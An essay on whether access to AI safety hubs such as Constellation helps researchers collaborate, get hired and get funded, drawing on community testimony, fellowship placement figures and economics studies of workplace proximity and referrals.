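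Academic studies of the field's culture haven't looked closely at the hubs either. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They cite earlier scholars' charge that AI safety shuts out people who aren't in the "in-group", but their own survey was about research methods. In it, they found that technical researchers collaborate less across disciplines than others do.

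The main ethnography is Ahmed and colleagues' *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises it as describing a community with close-knit networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and some risk of everybody thinking alike. That description may be right, but Ahmed and colleagues studied online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, not in-person social life at hubs such as Constellation.

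### Keeping quiet inside

The 2023 critique is still the main source on lunch at Constellation. About ten people, five of them members, told the critics that they felt social pressure there to defer to others or act in a certain way. A commenter called Larks objected that this was too vague to mean anything. Larks argued that every organisation puts some pressure on people, even if only to wipe down exercise machines after use, and that readers could not tell whether the pressure at Constellation was any worse.

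The critics, who posted under the name Omega, agreed that it was hard to judge and revised the text. The new version said that people felt pressure to conform or defer, for example in lunchtime conversations, and couldn't be as free or loose as they liked. The critics told Larks that people felt they had to fit in with what they thought funders and senior leaders wanted. They believed the pressure was stronger at Constellation than at the Lightcone Offices or Open Philanthropy's own offices.

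The revised complaint is still vague, but it has an identifiable subject. Disagreeing with a stranger at lunch carries little risk in most offices. It feels riskier if the stranger might be assessing your grant next month, even if they would enjoy the argument and soon forget it.

The Berkeley interviews include a young AI safety researcher, "Hamlet", who took great care never to ask a stupid question. He had come to find mentors and collaborators, and feared that people would dismiss him if they thought he was dumb. So he kept quiet, apart from an occasional sophisticated remark. He recognised that the high standards that intimidated him also made for very good conversations. By the time the interviews came out, he endorsed this account less strongly.

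Hamlet wasn't unusual in that. Of the 23 stories, the speakers later endorsed 11 as strongly as before, three more strongly, six less strongly and three not at all. Endorsement weakened most in the six stories about people censoring themselves at work, where only one speaker's endorsement was unchanged. One of the others had avoided criticising Anthropic to friends who worked there, partly because he might apply for a job there himself. He later endorsed this less strongly with friends, but stood by it with more distant acquaintances.

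Perhaps these people had become more confident, or the atmosphere had improved, or they had been having a bad month in February 2023, soon after FTX collapsed. Some may also have become nervous about seeing their words in print. In any case, the interviews are weak evidence of a lasting climate of fear. One graduate, "Romeo", also told the interviewer that he felt in his first week in Berkeley that he had finally come home, and he still felt that way when the stories came out.

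People can also hold back without being afraid, because those around them share a settled idea of what is worth discussing. After the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, closed in 2024, a former visitor to Constellation compared the two in an online discussion. The visitor said it had seemed more acceptable at the institute to question whether AI risk was real, and that an odd idea that might get fifteen minutes over lunch at Constellation could have turned into three hours at a whiteboard in Oxford. Somebody who works at Constellation replied that this was mostly because people there have jobs to do, whereas the institute paid people to think about whatever they liked. The visitor agreed that the jobs mattered, but thought they had shaped the culture too. The visitor also valued Constellation's focus and didn't want it simply to copy Oxford.

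The critics had promised a separate post about Constellation, which might have settled some of this, but it seems never to have appeared. Omega announced that it would next publish critiques of two AI companies, Conjecture and Anthropic, and published the first in June 2023. The group then took what *Omega's Shortform* called "a short break". In January 2025 its account still showed only two critiques and an introduction.

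One of the anonymous critics said they had taken the negative response hard after giving up many weekends to the work, and thought people might have phrased their comments differently if the authors had been named. Others objected to the anonymity itself. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepts it for whistleblowing and very sensitive matters, but argues that people accused over their competence or character have a right to know who is accusing them.

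That principle is fair but hard to apply in a field this small. Critics who sign their names may later need a job, a grant or a desk from the people they criticised, but if they stay anonymous they can't easily prove anything. Omega said it wanted to publish because so much criticism of AI safety organisations is private and junior people don't hear it. Newcomers are then the last to learn about a problem that members have been discussing for months.

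Recent signed testimony is much warmer. Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, says on Constellation's home page that it is the only place where he has felt part of the kind of team he always wanted to belong to. There's no reason to doubt him, and his account is some evidence that people from outside the Bay Area can feel at home there. But Constellation chose the testimonials, and they are unlikely to include people who left because they felt they couldn't speak freely.

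## What informal contact adds to research

Sharing a building could improve a researcher's work in several ways, most obviously by making collaborators easier to find. You can learn from a website what somebody has published, but not whether they're free next month, whether they're tired of their current project or whether you'd enjoy working with them. Economists call the time and effort of finding this out a search cost, and eating lunch at the same table lowers it a good deal.

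Researchers who share a building also hear about results long before they are published. Someone who learns over dinner that a promising method failed can avoid spending a month on it, and might never have read about the failure, because people seldom publish failures. Researchers also get feedback sooner, and an objection is most useful before anyone has run the experiment. In its 2025 call for fellows, Constellation praised being able to "poke your head into someone's office" and get an opinion on the spot.

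Informal contact also passes on knowledge that people rarely write down, such as whose results to trust and which problems are harder than they look. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says in a testimonial for Constellation that talking to people there was essential to forming his views on how AI might cause harm and which safety research to prioritise. It would be hard to learn all of this from papers, because researchers usually don't write up the projects they decided against.

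### What people at the hubs report

On the page with Marks's testimonial, Constellation makes the stronger claim that some papers exist only because their authors met in its building. It features four papers there, including *Subliminal Learning*, on how language models pass on traits through hidden signals in data, and *Persona Vectors*, on monitoring and controlling models' character traits. It doesn't say which of the four, if any, exist because of such a meeting.

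Some papers probably did come from meetings at the hubs, since many researchers have eaten together there for several years. But "some" could mean two papers or fifty. People who work on the same narrow subject in the same city might also have met elsewhere within a year, and if they hadn't, they would presumably have written other papers.

Ben Pace saw much less of this at the Lightcone Offices. In messages that Lightcone published in 2023, he wrote that he thought few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people with a long history. He thought people "did not do much to invest in each other", partly because the office didn't include other parts of their lives, such as socialising. The exceptions he named included a series of maths talks and how teams worked together on shard theory, an account of how trained systems come to have values.

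Pace may have missed some of the office's benefits. Before it closed, he interviewed the heads of the three organisations based there and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of "a number of positive effects" he hadn't known about, though he didn't list them. Neither Pace nor Constellation is a neutral source, since Constellation recruits fellows and Pace was explaining why his team was closing an office.

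### Chance placement as evidence

Better testimony wouldn't settle how much informal contact adds to research, because hubs choose whom they admit. Suppose a count found that hub members write three times as many joint papers as other researchers in the field. The hub might have caused the difference, or it might have admitted sociable, well-connected people who would have written those papers anyway. The second explanation is a selection effect, meaning that insiders differed from outsiders before they were admitted.

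The way around this is to study cases where researchers didn't choose whom they sat near. If a lottery puts two people in the same room, they can't be there because they already wanted to work together. If roommates then collaborate more than chance would explain, sharing the room must be the cause. Nobody seems to have studied this at an AI safety hub, but economists have done this kind of study, or something close to it, elsewhere.

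Boudreau, Brady and colleagues report the cleanest test in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They worked with Harvard Medical School to turn a grant competition into an experiment. Researchers who wanted a $50,000 grant for new uses of medical imaging had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly divided the 402 participants among separate rooms, where they spent 90 minutes viewing and discussing each other's posters. Afterwards everybody received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find each other.

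Of the pairs who came on the same evening but were in different rooms, 0.16% later applied for a grant together. Of the pairs in the same room, 0.28% did, an increase of 75%. That was 19 pairs, where Boudreau and colleagues would have expected about 11 without any effect, so the increase comes from about eight extra pairs. They put the plausible range for the increase at 4% to 112%, and in their simplest analysis the effect is significant only at the 10% level. Reviewers scored the same-room pairs' applications much like the others.

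These numbers help explain what Pace saw. Among 100 people with access to an office, there are 4,950 possible pairs. At the Harvard rates, about eight pairs would start collaborating if the office made no difference, and about 14 would if it worked as well as the shared rooms did. This is only a rough guide because the rates come from a single grant round. Six extra collaborations could be valuable, but a manager might easily call them few in an office of 100 people.

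His exception for people with a long history also fits the evidence, since most people who want a collaborator go back to someone they have worked with before. At Harvard, the effect of sharing a room was only about 1% as large as the association with having published together before.

The removal of asbestos from a Paris university provides a longer test. In 1996 scientists reported on the dangers of asbestos, France banned it from public buildings, and a separate agency began clearing it from the Jussieu campus. Between 1997 and 2014 the agency moved laboratories in five waves, often at short notice and with little regard for where they wanted to go. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) combines the labs' locations with 39,527 of their publications to examine what happened when researchers who did not know each other began working near each other.

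Before the moves began, labs in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than labs in different buildings. Once the asbestos-related moves partly determined where labs were located, the gap shrank to 14% and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original gap was apparently a selection effect, because labs had settled near the partners they wanted.

Catalini compared each pair of labs before and after it came to share a building, and found that the chance of the pair collaborating in a given year rose by about 1.5 percentage points. The average for all pairs was 0.4%, so he describes this as an increase of 3.5 times. The cruder comparison between labs in the same building and labs in different buildings probably didn't show this increase because former neighbours often kept working together after the moves separated them, which raised the figure for labs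 in different buildings.

Collaboration didn't rise before the labs moved, so the labs don't seem to have arranged to sit beside partners they had already chosen. When neighbouring labs wrote papers together, the papers were 1.36 times more likely to be among the most-cited quarter. There also seem to have been more papers in the least-cited quarter. Catalini's explanation is that working with a neighbour takes less effort, so people put more into their good ideas and also pursue some weaker ones.

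### How long it takes and how long it lasts

Separating two labs had no clear effect on whether they collaborated. Clancy, who discusses the Paris study in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, argues that being close matters a great deal for starting a relationship but much less for maintaining it. If that's right, a hub could do more good by bringing in new people than by housing the same ones for years. Visitors could keep working together by video call after they leave, which is roughly how a visiting fellowship works.

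In Paris, relationships took at least two years to start after two labs became neighbours, but Constellation's visiting fellows stay for six months at most. At Harvard, people needed only a few weeks, but they had a grant to apply for and a deadline. A hub that wants quick results from short stays might therefore do better to give visitors a reason to work together, such as a small fund for joint projects, than to rely on informal contact over lunch.

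AI safety research probably moves faster than research at many of the Jussieu labs, some of which needed heavy equipment. Two researchers with laptops can have a paper out within months of meeting, so the delay may be shorter, though nobody has measured the difference.

### How far it reaches

Access to a building may be worth less than it seems, because people learn mostly from those who sit very near them. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 start-ups in a large American coworking space over 30 months. They recorded which web tools each start-up used, such as error-tracking software, and whether it adopted tools its neighbours already had. A start-up within 20 metres of another was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt one of its tools. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors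 did.

Roche, Oettl and Catalini called the assignment of rooms random when they first reported this work, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, in 2022. In the accepted version they more accurately call it "exogenous", meaning that it did not depend on the start-ups' own choices. Managers gave each vacant room to someone on a waiting list, with priority for technology companies and local ones, rather than holding a lottery. But neighbours were no more alike than other pairs on the measures the researchers checked. Only two of 1,000 simulations with made-up neighbours produced an effect as large as the real one.

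Shared kitchens and sitting areas extended the effect over longer distances. According to NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary of the study, start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart influenced each other only if they had access to a common area, and then by over four percentage points. This is good news for the hubs, several of which serve daily communal meals. It also suggests that two members of a hub as big as Mox could have quite different experiences depending on where they sit and whether they come to lunch.

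Copying a neighbour's error-tracking software resembles some of what people say they get from hubs, such as a tip about a better tool from someone who has already tried it. It is still far from having a new idea about how to make AI safe. The effect was strongest where start-ups had many tools to choose from, and absent where they had few. Researchers new to AI safety also face many options, with little published guidance on choosing between them.

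People can also have useful conversations outside offices. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone location data from about 50,000 workers at companies in and around Silicon Valley to check whether companies whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more often. They counted a meeting whenever workers from two different buildings spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square, about 150 metres wide.

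Companies that want to learn from each other arrange meetings, so a simple correlation between meetings and learning would prove little. Atkin and colleagues therefore predicted how often two companies' workers would meet from the movements of people at neighbouring companies in unrelated industries. If staff from a bakery and a law firm often cross paths, the local roads and cafés probably also bring together workers from the software companies next door to each. The researchers also left out meetings within five kilometres of either company, in case it had chosen its location to be near people it wanted to meet.

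"The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions" estimates that removing a quarter of all face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce patent citations between workplaces there by about 8%. The method is clever but indirect. It infers meetings from phones located in the same 150-metre square, but their owners may never speak, and a citation shows only that someone knew of an invention. Still, the study covers the region where all the hubs except LISA are, and it suggests that a Bay Area researcher without access to any hub already gets some of the benefit of informal contact at cafés and parties.

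The pandemic offers rougher evidence. Gaetani, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?* that densely populated places' lead in producing novel inventions fell by 18.5% to 22.9% in 2020 and 2021. Data on people's movements suggest that reduced local contact explains a significant part of the decline. Most of the lead remained, even though many people had stopped going to the office.

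### Who gains from whom

The studies conflict on whether people learn more from those like them or unlike them. At Harvard, 11 of the 19 same-room pairs who applied together worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. For people in different clinical areas, sharing a room had no detectable effect. In Paris, by contrast, labs that had previously used different keywords and cited different papers accounted for most of the gain, and Catalini detected little gain among labs with similar interests. In the coworking space, proximity also helped start-ups most when they were in different markets.

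The length of contact may explain this. In 90 minutes, a neurologist can learn that another neurologist has the right scanner, but would need longer to see how a dermatologist's problem relates to their own. Neighbours who meet every day for years have that time. But similar labs in Paris probably already knew about each other from conferences and journals, and so had less to discover.

In *Engineering serendipity* (2021), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues varied who had the chance to meet at a medical research symposium, used electronic badges to record who interacted, and followed the participants' publications for six years. Scientists who met wrote 1.2 more papers together when their interests partly overlapped. But those from the same field cited each other's work between three and seven times less, which Lane and colleagues attribute to competition.

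This evidence counts against admitting people to hubs for "fit". Many established AI safety researchers read the same forums, go to the same events and know roughly what the others are doing. They resemble the similar labs in Paris, so putting them in the same building may add less than their enthusiasm for it suggests. A security engineer or a lawyer who has never met any of them could gain and contribute more. Constellation mixes technical researchers with people who work on policy, which looks more promising than bringing together more people who study the insides of language models.

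However, admitting different kinds of people isn't enough if they don't mix. The coworking space held a lunch for about 250 people every Friday, and dissimilar start-ups were less likely to attend the same lunches. When they did, they picked up more of each other's tools. Start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbours were also the most likely to raise money, but only if they came to lunch. Attendance was a choice, so this last result could reflect the sort of founder who goes. It still fits the worry that a newcomer who is afraid of asking a stupid question gets little from having a desk.

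### Whether neighbours come to work on the same things

In Paris, labs that shared a building gradually began to cite the same papers, even in work they did separately. As with collaboration, this took at least two years. When the moves separated labs, their reading became less similar again. Contact therefore spreads ideas but also draws people towards the same ones, so a field that gathers its best researchers in a few buildings may explore fewer ideas. Oliver Habryka reported that many people in alignment thought better away from Berkeley, which would make sense if they had been trying to do something unfashionable.

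Catalini also found that new neighbours took the place of other partners. While labs were away from their original buildings, the share of their campus partners who came from other labs in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share from labs in other buildings fell by 3.7 points. Collaboration between labs therefore made up less of their work overall. This may be partly because the moves gave many labs neighbours they wouldn't have chosen, and a hub that picks its members carefully might avoid the problem. Even so, a count of papers that began over lunch will overstate what a hub adds unless it also accounts for the papers its members would have written with people elsewhere.

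### What nobody has measured at the hubs

In most of these studies, everyone already had a place. The Harvard researchers all came to the event, the Paris labs all belonged to the campus, and the start-ups had all rented rooms, so the studies compared sitting near one insider with sitting near another. A hub's admissions staff decide whether a person spends the next few months in the building or elsewhere, perhaps in another country where they may know nobody else who works on AI safety. Admission could have a much larger effect than anything measured within one campus, or a smaller one for someone who already has good collaborators at home.

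None of the five hubs seems to have published a survey of its users, or figures on how many projects started there, in 2025 or 2026. Constellation intends to look into this, and its job advert *Program Coordinator* describes a full-time role "focused on measuring and improving our program effectiveness" and the experience of users. Hubs could start by asking fellows whom they met and what came of it, though people tend to give favorable answers about a place that has fed and housed them for free.

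The staff would learn more from a lottery. Reviewers who have ranked the applicants for a fellowship usually find it easy to choose the best few and hard to separate the next thirty. Constellation could draw lots among those thirty and compare the winners' work with the losers' two or three years later. One round would include too few people to show much, so Constellation would have to repeat the lottery for several years. It would also have to publish the results even if they were disappointing.

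## Whether access helps people get hired

Some people have gone from a hub to a job within months. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra, Constellation's fellowship for people moving into AI safety, and joined METR's policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research during his fellowship and now runs a team at Redwood. Both credit the programme in testimonials on Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, which now also lists Bhatt as a mentor.

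Chen and Bhatt might have found similar jobs without Astra, but their route seems common. A newcomer hears about an opening, or meets someone who will soon have one. The newcomer then does a small piece of work with a more senior person, whose recommendation gets them onto a shortlist. Lunch in a shared office helps most with the first step, but employers seem to care most about the later ones.

### Hearing about an opening

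Part of the advantage of access is hearing about job openings. In 2026 a small team of people trying to move into AI safety interviewed staff at organisations in the field about how they hire. The staff described approaching someone they already knew, taking up a departing colleague's suggestion, or hiring through a relationship that began at a conference. People who eat with these staff every day are more likely to come to mind when a job opens.

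Close friends tend to hear the same news about jobs, so they aren't always the best source of it. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that people find jobs more easily through "weak ties", meaning acquaintances they seldom see or talk to. Between 2015 and 2019, the professional networking site LinkedIn randomly varied the connections it recommended to over 20 million users, so some people made more weak ties than others by chance. A team that included LinkedIn staff tested the idea using the 2015 experiment, which had produced 19 million new connections, by measuring how often people later joined a company where a new contact already worked.

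In the raw data, close contacts seemed to lead to more of these moves. But when the researchers used only the differences due to chance, the contacts with whom people exchanged the fewest messages led to the most moves. The probability of a job move rose with the number of connections two people had in common, up to about ten, and then fell.

A lunch companion from another organisation fits this description fairly well, at least at first. After a year in the same building, two people may know all the same colleagues and have less news for each other. But on LinkedIn, the estimated chance that a new connection led to a job move was below 1%, and people who joined a contact's company hadn't necessarily had help from the contact, so a hub's advantage would have to come from meeting a lot of people.

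Outsiders can also find plenty of openings without meeting anybody. The job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, has over 300 AI safety roles, according to its newsletter *Survey results*. But the bigger obstacle for outsiders seems to be having nobody to vouch for them, and a job board can't solve that.

### Working with someone who can vouch for you

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from across the field. It concluded that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trust. They learn more from either of these than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

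The main reason is a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors properly, so organisations look for people who can work almost independently from the start. A CV doesn't show how much help an applicant needed with the projects on it, but someone who worked with the applicant knows.

MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its fellows can leave with the kind of reference employers want. Its report is also one interviewer's synthesis, doesn't count how many people held each view, and covers governance jobs less thoroughly than technical ones. But some interviewees also criticized fellowships, saying that three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If three months of joint research is too short to judge this, three months of lunches is too, so lunch is useful mainly because it might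 lead to joint research.

Access to a hub won't help much with getting some jobs. Frontier AI companies prefer to hire from among their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, for jobs building safety measures into their products.

Connections seem to matter at least as much for generalists, who work in operations, management and organisation-building. The career-changers who ran the 2026 interviews approached about 20 organisations. Their first article is based on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Four participants said they most often hired through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. Open hiring rounds often drew few applicants, or applicants who didn't know enough about the field.

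Once employers were considering candidates for operations jobs, though, they relied mainly on practical work tests. Connections may therefore affect who gets considered more than who gets chosen. One small research organisation said it had no shortage of operations staff because a referral had just solved the problem. That outcome suits the employer and gives it little reason to make the job easier for strangers to find.

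The sample is tiny and mostly leaves out technical research organisations. The interviewers were also looking for generalist jobs in the field themselves, and admitted that this made them more likely to see a problem. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* came to a similar view from published sources. It argues that personal connections are a generalist's most promising route into the field because most fellowships select for research skills. Its author got in through an Astra place for field-builders, which provided a mentor, contacts and a move to the Bay Area, and couldn't imagine an outsider getting in without a similar opportunity.

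The career-changers then did 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with people who hire or match candidates. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, said entering AI safety was the most complicated career move they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

Five people on the hiring side described screening for values with questions that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. A person can pick this up in a few weeks at a hub without becoming better at the job. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered. Most of the professionals had come forward after reading the first article, so they were probably more frustrated than average. The interviewers also didn't separate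 those who had found jobs from those still looking.

Employers can also misjudge a whole profession when they have never worked with anyone in it. In a discussion of these interviews, a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Working with a former government employee for a month would test that belief far better than reading their CV.

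A 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours of 38 people who run leading organisations is more encouraging. Asked how candidates could improve their chances, they recommended courses and fellowships, and strongly emphasised publishing work where employers can see it. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research. They also advised going to events and getting to know people, especially in Washington.

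The published summary has no percentages, so it's hard to compare with the other interviews. It also reports advice, and people giving advice naturally suggest things a stranger can do, such as writing a blog post. If the survey had asked how each organisation found its last five employees, referrals might have come up more often.

Newcomers may need a reference even before they look for a job. The MATS fellowship's advice to applicants lists credible references among the marks of its strongest candidates. Someone hoping to get a trusted reference from a fellowship may therefore find it harder to get in without already having one.

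### How a fair employer can overlook a stranger

Employers have good reasons to take shortcuts. One organisation in the follow-up interviews received 670 applications for a single post. Reading each for five minutes would take 56 hours, and some would be largely written by AI. Ryan Kidd says MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations jobs, and he expects hiring to be more selective for jobs that depend on specialist knowledge or connections.

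Suppose 100 people apply for a research job and 20 of them are suitable. Among the suitable applicants, 60% have a good CV, compared with 30% of the rest. A strong, trusted reference is harder for unsuitable applicants to get, so 60% of the suitable applicants have one, but only 5% of the rest do. Suppose also that, within each group, people with good CVs are no more likely than others to have the reference.

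| What the employer sees | Suitable applicants | Unsuitable applicants | Chance that each is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| A good CV | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| A strong trusted reference | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Both | 7.2 | 1.2 | 86% |
| A good CV but no such reference | 4.8 | 22.8 | 17% |

Selecting by CV or by reference identifies 12 of the 20 suitable people, but references are much more useful because they let through only four unsuitable people instead of 24. An employer with time for ten interviews would expect to meet seven or eight suitable candidates by choosing from the 16 people with references, compared with about three by choosing on CVs.

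An excellent engineer with a good CV can miss out on an interview because nobody in AI safety has ever worked with her, even though she is as able as the people who get interviews and the employer has no prejudice against her. If the employer understands that no one was in a position to recommend her, the missing reference isn't evidence about her ability, and the estimated chance that she is suitable stays at one in three. That is still far below three in four, so she doesn't get an interview. If the employer assumes that somebody would have recommended her if she were any good, the estimate falls to 17%, which is lower than for an applicant about whom the employer knows nothing.

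She could catch up if the employer gave her a good test. If 60% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people pass it, and the result doesn't otherwise depend on their CVs, a pass would raise her chance of being suitable from one in three to three in four. She would then look as promising as somebody with only a reference. But marking tests takes time too, and an employer who already has 16 recommended candidates may not bother.

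Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials designed purely to identify good people. These would let them screen four or five times as many candidates as longer fellowships do. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering traits such as independence and speed. This would make references easier to compare, but only for people who already have a mentor.

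Employers can also look for people whose achievements are publicly recorded. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes an event called Praxis, whose organisers searched a decade of competition results for champion debaters and invited them to two days of talks on AI safety. The debaters didn't need to know anyone in the field to be invited. This approach is harder to use for operations managers, because they aren't publicly ranked.

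References from a hub are particularly prone to double counting. Two independent strong references of the kind in the table raise the chance that a person is suitable to 97%, but if the second referee is only repeating what the first said, the chance stays at 75%. An employer who hears the same praise from several people in one building may think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

### What a reference is worth in practice

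The numbers in the example are invented, and real references may be much less reliable. The best evidence for trusting known referees comes from universities. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examines admissions to economics PhD programmes from 2013 to 2019. Referees who wrote letters for several applicants had more influence than those who wrote only one, and their letters were more informative. That makes sense, since a reader who has seen ten letters from the same professor can tell which are enthusiastic.

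The evidence is weaker in AI safety. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared 86 fellows from one cohort. Mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.31 to the other 54. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research were rated lower than those without one (7.18 against 7.67), which fits the complaint about professors. But once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account, knowing whether a fellow had an AI safety referee didn't improve its predictions of mentor ratings.

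This comparison probably understates how informative references are, because it leaves out everyone MATS rejected, and people who got in without a well-known referee must usually have been impressive in some other way. It also covers only where the referees worked, not what they wrote. Still, a difference of a third of a point gives little reason to think that AI safety references are as powerful as the one in the example. Other parts of the application weren't very reliable either, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the MATS selection analysis, depending on the cohort.

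The best experimental evidence on referrals comes from a European grocery chain that introduced a scheme for employees to recommend people for jobs. In *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 238 of the chain's stores into groups, some of which told their employees about the scheme or paid them bonuses of different sizes for referrals. Having a scheme reduced staff turnover by 15%.

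Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the improvement in retention came from workers whom nobody had referred, who also stayed longer in stores with the referral scheme. The best-supported explanation is that employees like having a say in hiring. So if an AI safety organisation's referred staff stay longer, that doesn't necessarily mean it found better people through referrals.

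Larger bonuses brought in more referrals but worse ones. When the chain extended the scheme to the whole company, Friebel and colleagues found that employees still referred few people for grocery jobs but many for other jobs, which they considered more attractive. The results fit the idea that people make referrals partly for money and partly to help their friends. AI safety jobs are very attractive to the people who want them, so hub members probably get plenty of requests for recommendations. But members have a reason to be careful that a cashier may not have, because other organisations in the building will stop listening to them if they recommend everybody.

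### The hubs' placement figures

Constellation has published the clearest figure on jobs. It reports on its Astra page that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organisations such as Redwood, METR, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. A forum advert titled *Astra Fellowship* describes the programme as a pipeline into full-time work. Constellation says only that "dozens" of past participants across all its programmes have moved into safety jobs at such organisations.

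How impressive the 80% is depends on how many of the fellows would have got these jobs without the programme. There is a selection effect here too, because Constellation looks for people who have relevant experience and want to work on AI safety full-time, and such people are unusually likely to end up in the field anyway. If 24 of 30 fellows got jobs, the figure would be 80% whether the programme made the difference for 15 of them or for three.

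There is some reason to think that many people would have been hired without access to a hub. In an alumni survey by MATS, 30% said they would have taken part in its programme without a stipend, and people that determined don't usually give up after one rejection. Chris Clay went through the profiles of 647 alumni of nine programmes, including MATS but not Astra, for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* and found that roughly 80% were still working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and warned that the figure was only a rough guide. Even so, it doesn't suggest that fellowships run by hubs place people much better than other fellowships do.

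It's also hard to say which part of Astra helps people get hired. Fellows now get $8,400 a month, a mentor, career support and, if they're doing experiments, about $15,000 a month for computing. They also eat lunch with people who work in the field. Constellation expects many fellows to join the organisations that provide the mentors, so the fellowship effectively gives these employers a trial of several months. Ordinary visitors with a desk get much less.

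MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 123 who took part, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs, 24 said it had given them professional connections, and 21 said their mentor's reference had helped. MATS emphasises connections and validation in its commentary, although improved skills were the most common single answer. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, and people can't always tell why an employer hired them.

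A better approach would be to compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. If a programme ranks 500 applicants and accepts 30, the 30th and the 31st are probably about equally good. If the people just above the line get many more jobs than those just below it, the programme is the most likely explanation. Staff already have the rankings and could find most of the jobs on public profiles.

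As with a lottery, a single round would include too few people to show much. If 16 of the 20 people just above the line got jobs, and ten of the 20 just below it did, the gap would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Several programmes could combine their data to reduce that margin. The comparison would also be a poor guide to the very best applicants, who may benefit more than people near the line, or less, because employers want them anyway. And some people who narrowly miss one fellowship get into another, so the comparison would partly be between Astra and other fellowships.

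An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026, including Astra and MATS, found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants. People who run the programmes have objected that choosing fellows at random could waste scarce mentors' time. Comparing applicants who narrowly missed selection with those who were narrowly accepted avoids that objection because it uses decisions staff have already made.

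Public service fellowships in the United States have been tested in roughly this way. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* followed more than 2,000 applicants to four programmes and compared fellows with finalists who hadn't taken part. It compared changes in the two groups' careers over time, which helps account for differences that existed beforehand. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The gap later shrank but remained eight years after the fellowship began.

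A fellowship can have a large and lasting effect on where people work, even when fellows are compared with applicants who nearly got in. Astra's effect could be smaller, because a good AI safety researcher can apply directly to dozens of small organisations, whereas government hiring is slow and full of formal barriers that a fellowship can bypass. It could also be larger, because small AI safety organisations put a lot of weight on having worked with someone, and a fellowship provides that experience.

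Even a good estimate of the effect on fellows would leave out the people who lost the jobs to them. If an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the fellowship changed who got the job without adding anyone to the field. A funder should count that placement for very little, apart from the time it saved the employer. But it matters a great deal to the applicant who would have got the job, and critics have this applicant in mind when they say that access to a hub gives people an unfair advantage.

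## Whether access helps people get funded

Whether an AI safety project gets a grant often depends on one or two people. A grantmaker receives a proposal or finds a project, investigates it and writes a recommendation, and someone more senior approves it. The grantmaker may also suggest a bigger budget, cut part of the plan, or hold back half the money until there are results. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes three ways a grant can begin: someone sends in a proposal, an existing grantee comes up for renewal, or the staff decide that an organisation ought to exist and look for a founder.

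Knowing a grantmaker probably helps most when staff are looking for a founder, because they can only approach people they have heard of. But it could also help someone answering an open call. A researcher who mentions an idea to a grantmaker over lunch may learn that it's worth writing up, or that the funder would never pay for it. A grantmaker who has already debated the idea will understand a two-page proposal better than someone new to it. The person who approves the grant may know little about the subject, and a former Coefficient grantmaker wrote in 2026 that even grants that look obvious to a specialist need somebody to argue for them internally. Grantmakers can do this more easily for people whose work they know well.

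Grantmakers may also overlook a short track record in someone they know. Funders in a young field sometimes have to support people with short records, since hardly anyone has a long one, and these grants can turn out very well. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. Two years later it gave $10 million to Redwood Research, which was also new.

### Open Philanthropy, Redwood and Constellation in 2023

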